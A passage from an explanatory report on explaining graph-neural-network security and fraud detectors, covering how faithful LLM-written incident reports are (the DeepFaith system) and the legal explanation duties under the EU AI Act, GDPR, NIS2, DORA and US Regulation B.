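| Privilege escalation | The account `admin` switched to `root`, the account with full control |
| Potential theft of data | An outgoing connection, with no record of what it carried |
| ATT&CK technique "Windows Command Shell" | `sshd` and `su`, which point to Linux or a similar system |

Only the second claim follows from the log, and even that switch might have been authorised. The narrative is an illustration, not the output of a tested system, but its mistakes are instructive because it sounds right. An analyst who believed it might search for a Windows command shell on a machine that does not run Windows.

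A practitioner quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that analysts spend a significant amount of time on report templates and alert summaries, and some had begun to use language models for this. The models' output needs checking. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were more consistent.

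Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, try to prevent such errors when the report starts from a GNN. Their system works in four steps:

1. It converts the explanatory subgraph into short statements, each made of two items and the relation between them, and adds the important times, the likely stage of the attack and the reason for the proposed response.
2. It puts these into a prompt that tells the language model to claim nothing else.
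3. The model writes a summary, a timeline and a justification for the response.
4. A checker splits the report into single claims and compares each with the evidence.

The checker calculates

F = (claims that the evidence supports) / (all claims in the report)

and sends the report back for rewriting if F is below 0.8. A report with ten claims can therefore pass with two unsupported ones. In the paper's own example, a report passes with 0.83.

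The researchers simulated attacks on a test network and compared DeepFaith with three other ways of writing the report.

| Method | Supported claims, % | Invented events, % |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72 | 5.2 |
| Language model alone | 68 | 21.4 |
| Language model that first writes out its reasoning | 75 | 15.8 |
| DeepFaith | 92 | 6.1 |

DeepFaith invented far fewer events than the plain language model, though slightly more than the template. The template's main fault was leaving out critical evidence, which it did at a rate of 22.5%. It scored 72% for supported claims, even though it only copies fields from the evidence and so should make almost no unsupported claims. This suggests that the checker misses some supported claims, and DeepFaith's score of 92% may be off for the same reason.

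The larger limitation is that the checker compares the report only with the model's evidence, not with what happened. If a self-explainable GNN used the harmless log entry D as its code for "attack", a report that blamed the login service's log could earn a perfect score. If the explainer omitted the password file, the checker would not detect the omission. The measure that Phan and colleagues call faithfulness covers only the step from the subgraph to the text, so the step from the detector to the subgraph needs a separate test.

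DeepFaith also words its reports firmly when the model assigns an attack stage a high probability and cautiously when the probability is low. The researchers say this helps analysts calibrate their trust, but no analyst read the reports. The wording could help if attacks that the model places in a stage with 78% probability, as in their example, are in that stage about 78% of the time. If the model is overconfident, the firm wording will make readers overconfident too. The drone study is a reason to test such reports with analysts before using them, because the group that received explanations in fluent prose was the least likely to stand by a correct judgment when the detector was wrong.

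## What the law and auditors require to be explained

European and American rules require organisations to explain particular things to particular people, but they do not require security models in general to be explainable. Most intrusion detectors fall outside the strictest of these rules, and some of the European rules do not apply until the end of 2027. Suppliers and researchers nevertheless often cite regulation as a reason for explaining alerts.

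Four duties are easy to confuse, because people use the word "explain" for all of them.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Main rules | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision | The person affected | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22; AI Act, Article 86; US credit rules | Why the decision went this way |
| Inform users for oversight | The organisation and staff using the system | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | How to read the output and when to distrust it |
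| Report an incident | A public authority | NIS2, DORA | What happened, how serious it is and what caused it |
| Document a model | An auditor or supervisor | AI Act, Articles 11 and 12; guidance for banks | How the model was built, tested and changed |

The GDPR is the EU's data-protection law. NIS2 is the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy and health, and DORA contains the corresponding rules for financial firms.

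### The AI Act's high-risk list and its dates

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that the deployer, who uses it, can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

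A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift (the Annex I route), or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive and state that human involvement does not affect the classification, so a supplier cannot take a product off the list by requiring an analyst to confirm each result. A companion document, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

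The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. As of December 2026, neither article requires anyone to make a detector interpretable.

It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It entitles a person to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Read literally, the Act already grants this right, because Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the Act's general starting date of 2 August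 2026 has not changed and that the Omnibus delays only individual obligations and certain categories of system.

Two other provisions suggest that the duty to explain does not apply yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether any system has that status yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts most systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It would be odd if deployers of those systems owed explanations now and stopped owing them in December 2027. This narrower reading is more convincing, but until a court settles the matter, a careful deployer would answer a request for an explanation rather than rely on the delay.

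### What the Court of Justice requires under the GDPR

The GDPR's right to an explanation already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

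The leading case on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this account did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

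An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the woman who had been scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company must still explain a complex calculation, and the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

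The words "actually applied" matter most for the choice of explainer because they make faithfulness part of the legal standard, although the Court did not specify how to test it. A plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its decision would therefore not be enough. The Court also held that the company would have to explain any difference between the actual result and the one it had communicated.

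In its judgment, the Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it as one option for this kind of profiling, not as a general rule.

The ruling covers only decisions within Article 22, which normally excludes a decision that an analyst makes after a real investigation. A token review probably isn't enough to take a decision outside the article. In an earlier case, decided in 2023 and concerning the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the firm receiving it draws strongly on that score. A security team that confirms nearly every verdict from its detector may therefore still have to explain those verdicts, even if a person signs off on each one.

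### An intrusion alert on a server

Suppose the detector raises its alert about the example server and the SOC disconnects the machine.

The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III covers only safety components, even if the server belongs to an electricity company. According to the European Commission, a system used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. Its draft guidelines give the example of a system that monitors an energy network's traffic, detects anomalous patterns and alerts security staff, but operates independently of the systems that control the grid. Most intrusion detectors in the research literature, including KAIROS, fit that description.

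Detectors that monitor physical processes come closer to being high-risk. The same guidelines classify a system as high-risk if it finds anomalies in data from an electricity grid and supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown. The detector that Koistinen and colleagues tested on a water-treatment plant read pressure and flow sensors in one version and network traffic in another. The sensor version could well be a safety component if a waterworks used it to decide when to stop pumps, but the traffic version would probably not be one if it were used only to alert a SOC. The draft also limits the entry to operators that a member state has identified as critical.

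Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026) says the guidance on Annex I identifies AI used for cybersecurity as potentially in scope, so a detector built into a regulated product needs a separate check. Even a detector that did fall under the critical-infrastructure entry would give individuals no right to an explanation, because Article 86 excludes that entry.

The GDPR adds little here because disconnecting a server is not normally a decision about a person. That could change if the system automatically locked someone out of an account they needed for work. The logs behind the alert may contain personal data, such as user names, but a right to see those data is different from a right to learn why a model flagged a process.

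Incident reporting is the duty most likely to matter. Article 23 of NIS2 requires an organisation within its scope to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The fuller notification includes a first assessment of severity and impact and, where available, technical signs of the compromise. A final report, due within a month of that notification, must describe the incident, the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it, and the countermeasures. NIS2 is a directive, so national laws determine the details.

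DORA has a shorter first deadline. A financial firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The second regulation in the EU's "digital omnibus" package would create a single entry point for incident reports, but Parliament was still considering it when Kowalski wrote in August 2026.

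These reports don't have to explain why a GNN gave an event a high score. The authority needs to know how the intruder got in and what they did. An explanatory subgraph can help analysts find those facts faster, but if it leaves out the outside address, a report copied from it would also omit that address, which other organisations could use to protect themselves.

### An insider-threat flag on an employee

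Suppose a GNN learns which employees behave unusually from their log-ins, file access and emails. It gives one employee a high risk score, and the employer suspends her after a talk with the security team.

Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people at work, or to make decisions about dismissal. Whether it covers the detector depends largely on what the provider intends the detector for. It covers a product that ranks employees by the risk they pose, but probably not one that looks for stolen accounts, even if the alerts contain employees' names. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines exclude workplace systems used solely for safety or to fulfil statutory obligations, provided that nobody also uses them for assessment. A hospital could therefore argue that it monitors accounts because NIS2 requires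 it to manage security risks, but that argument becomes much weaker if the scores appear in personnel files.

The Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including reliability and behaviour. An individual insider-risk score fits that definition closely. Splitting the product into modules would not make it exempt, because the European Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision about an individual as one system. An employer that turns an ordinary intrusion detector into a disciplinary tool may become its provider under Article 25, with the provider's obligations.

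If the system is high-risk, from December 2027 the employer will have to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it. The employer's staff will need the information and oversight powers described in Articles 13 and 14. The suspended employee could also invoke Article 86 to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

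This right is in one respect wider than the GDPR's, because it also covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output. The explanation must then include the human's part in the decision. The employer would have to say, for example, that the system flagged 400 downloads on a Sunday night, that a manager could find no business reason for them, and that the employee was suspended while the company examined her laptop. A list of the edges that raised her score would cover only the first point, and in a form that would be hard for her to answer.

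AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only where other EU law provides no equivalent right. However, it adds most in cases such as a suspension decided by a manager, where that condition may well be met because Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the decision.

Until then, the employee still has the GDPR's ordinary right of access to her data. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the company's credit profile of the woman as something she could obtain under this right. By the same reasoning, an employee could ask for her risk score, although the employer may have to protect colleagues named in the file, and national law may restrict access during an investigation.

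The flag alone does not require a report under NIS2 or DORA. If the downloads turn out to be a serious data theft, the same reporting deadlines apply as for theft by an outside intruder.

### A blocked payment

A bank's GNN scores each customer's transfer in a fraction of a second and can block it without human involvement. This seems to be the strongest case for a right to an explanation.

The AI Act doesn't require the bank to explain its fraud detector's decisions, because Articles 13, 14 and 86 apply to high-risk systems and the detector isn't one. Annex III lists systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but excepts those used to detect financial fraud. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* calls this a specific exemption, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte it covers systems whose main purpose is to detect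 fraud from patterns and anomalies. The articles would apply if the bank also used the fraud score to decide whether to grant the customer a loan, since the score would then help to evaluate creditworthiness.

Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply, because it has no exception for fraud detection as such. That depends on whether the block significantly affects the customer. A card payment that fails once and succeeds after a phone call probably doesn't, while a frozen account that holds someone's salary probably does. The amount alone does not decide this, since the Austrian case proceeded under Article 22 over a contract worth €10 a month. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which national or EU law may authorise automated decisions, but such a law must contain safeguards for the people affected.

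A short explanation can be difficult to make accurate. Suppose a detector blocks a transfer if the receiving account is new and either the amount is over €2,000 or the account has links to reported fraud, and a customer's transfer meets all three conditions. The bank could not truthfully say that a smaller transfer would have gone through, because the detector would still have blocked it for the links to fraud. It could correctly give the counterfactual that a transfer to an older account would have gone through, but this leaves out the other signs of risk. A better answer is that the account was new and the bank had at least one other sign of risk, including the amount.

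The EU's 2015 directive on payment services is narrower than the GDPR but will often be more useful to the customer. Under the directive, a bank that refuses a payment order must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and a way to correct factual mistakes, unless other law forbids it. This duty applies however significant the refusal is and whether or not it was automated. It calls for a reason the customer can act on, so "we could not confirm the recipient's name" would be more useful than a description of the model.

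If a faulty update to the detector blocked thousands of legitimate payments, the bank might have to report a major payment-related incident under DORA and give its root cause. A single blocked payment is not an incident under DORA. Because the model's behaviour would be the cause, the supervisor would need an explanation of it, which a report on an ordinary intrusion can omit.

### Credit refusals and model risk in the United States

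American law has required reasons for credit refusals for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

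The commentary even describes ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark:

shortfall = (average points of applicants who just passed) − (this applicant's points)

If those applicants averaged 30 points for length of credit history and this one got 10, the shortfall is 20. If they averaged 28 for income and this one got 25, the shortfall is only 3, so length of credit history is the principal reason. This is in effect a simple feature attribution with a fixed baseline. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

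An explainer's ranking therefore comes closer to satisfying this rule than to satisfying the European ones, provided that the ranking is accurate and its factors are understandable. An edge between two numbered accounts is not understandable. A lender whose GNN relied on the applicant's payments to particular people would have to say so, and could not give a more conventional reason instead.

Regulation B does not cover most blocked payments. A debit transfer is not credit, and refusing to authorise a purchase on an existing credit account is generally not an adverse action under the regulation. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B's rules on discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but not to those on adverse action notices.

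Banks have also been subject to guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from a wrong or misused model. In the best-known text, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asked for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. They also called for independent validation and continued monitoring, and applied the same principles to models bought from suppliers. A GNN that detects fraud fits the guidance's broad definition of a model. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they could adapt these practices to their size and that it did not require them to validate every model annually. Such guidance is easier to revise than a law, so a bank preparing for an examination has to check which version is in use.

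This kind of document concerns a model in general. Even many good explanations of single alerts would not show a validator how the detector performs on a new type of fraud or when the payment data change.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2021, proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. These explanations should be understandable to their intended audience and correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The principles separate an explanation's plausibility from its accuracy, so they are useful in a contract or an internal policy. They are voluntary, and a supplier that advertises a product as "NIST-compliant" because it follows them does not meet any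 legal requirement by doing so.

### Built-in explanations, post-hoc explanations and edge rankings

None of these rules favors built-in explanations over post-hoc ones. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, which can include an explainer added after training. The GDPR ruling concerns the content and form of the explanation, and Regulation B leaves the method open. Rudin proposes that anyone introducing a black box should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, but none of these rules includes such a requirement.

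An interpretable model can still make compliance easier. If a detector applies three written rules, the bank can name the rule that blocked the payment and show a court that the model contains it. A self-explainable GNN offers less certainty, because its explanation could be degenerate and so not describe the procedure actually applied.

A post-hoc explainer can give different reasons for the same decision each time it is run. Suppose a bank tells a customer that a payment was blocked because of the amount, then runs the explainer again and tells the regulator that the cause was the recipient's links to fraud. Both may be sufficient reasons, but the bank will struggle to show that either describes what its model did. Fixing the random seed would make the answers match without making them more complete, so it would be safer to report that more than one reason was sufficient.

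An edge ranking by itself would rarely satisfy any of the four duties, and somebody would still have to use it to write the explanation. The ranking is not intelligible to the person affected and does not state which personal data the organisation used. It may help staff who oversee the system to interpret its output, but Article 13 also requires information about accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. An incident report needs facts from the logs, and an auditor needs evidence about the whole model.

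*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the consumer group BEUC, argues that the information under Article 86 must be intelligible and must also enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This is a position on how to apply the Act, not a ruling, but it matches the purpose that the Court of Justice of the European Union gave for the right in the GDPR. It also suggests testing an explanation by whether the recipient could use it to point out a mistake. For example, a customer could use old statements to dispute "the account is new", but would have no way to dispute an importance score of 0.85.

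### Trade secrets, other people's data and fraudsters

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell the woman more. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled instead that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a country cannot have a rule that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did.

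The second ground is especially important for graph models, because a blocked transfer may depend on payments between people the customer has never met, and an explanatory subgraph would show those payments. In the invented case, the bank could mention links to reported fraud without naming the accounts. If the customer challenged the answer, the bank would give the full subgraph to the authority or court.

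The bank may also legitimately worry that a fraudster will use an explanation to avoid the next block. Experiments have shown that explanations can help outsiders copy a detector. The GDPR allows EU and national legislation to restrict the right of access when necessary and proportionate, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is also subject to such restrictions. Rules against money laundering can forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. But a restriction has to come from law, and the preamble to the GDPR states that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. Where the right to an explanation applies, the confidentiality of a fraud system is therefore a weak reason to refuse one.

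The duty to explain falls on the deployer, such as a bank or employer, but the deployer may be unable to answer the affected person or the court if its supplier does not disclose how the detector works. The purchase contract should require the supplier to provide this information when an authority or court asks for it, under confidentiality if necessary.

### Records that let an auditor repeat the explanation

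For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require technical documentation covering the system's general logic, the main design choices, the data, the tests and the measures that help deployers interpret its output. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. The system must also record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will not apply to most intrusion and fraud detectors, but the same records are useful in an internal audit or a lawsuit.

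Ordinary logs are not enough to repeat a GNN's explanation a year later, because the graph, the detector and the explainer's starting values may all have changed by then. For an alert that led to a serious decision, the organisation should save:

- the part of the graph the detector used, with all attributes, as it was when the alert fired
- the versions of the detector and the explainer, including weights, settings, threshold and random seed
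- the score, the full output of the explainer and the text or picture that the analyst saw
- any tests of the explanation, such as deleting an edge and rerunning the detector
- what the analyst decided, on what other evidence, and with what remaining doubts

The last item is easy to lose. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, for example, analysts deleted the AI companion's statements of uncertainty from tickets.

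A saved graph can show what dozens of employees or customers did on the day of an alert, and the GDPR forbids organisations to keep identifiable personal data for longer than they need it. Saving a full snapshot for every alert would be hard to justify when most alerts turn out to be harmless. A SOC can keep full snapshots only for alerts that led to a decision affecting a person or became reportable incidents, and delete them after a fixed period. For other alerts, it can keep just the score and model version.
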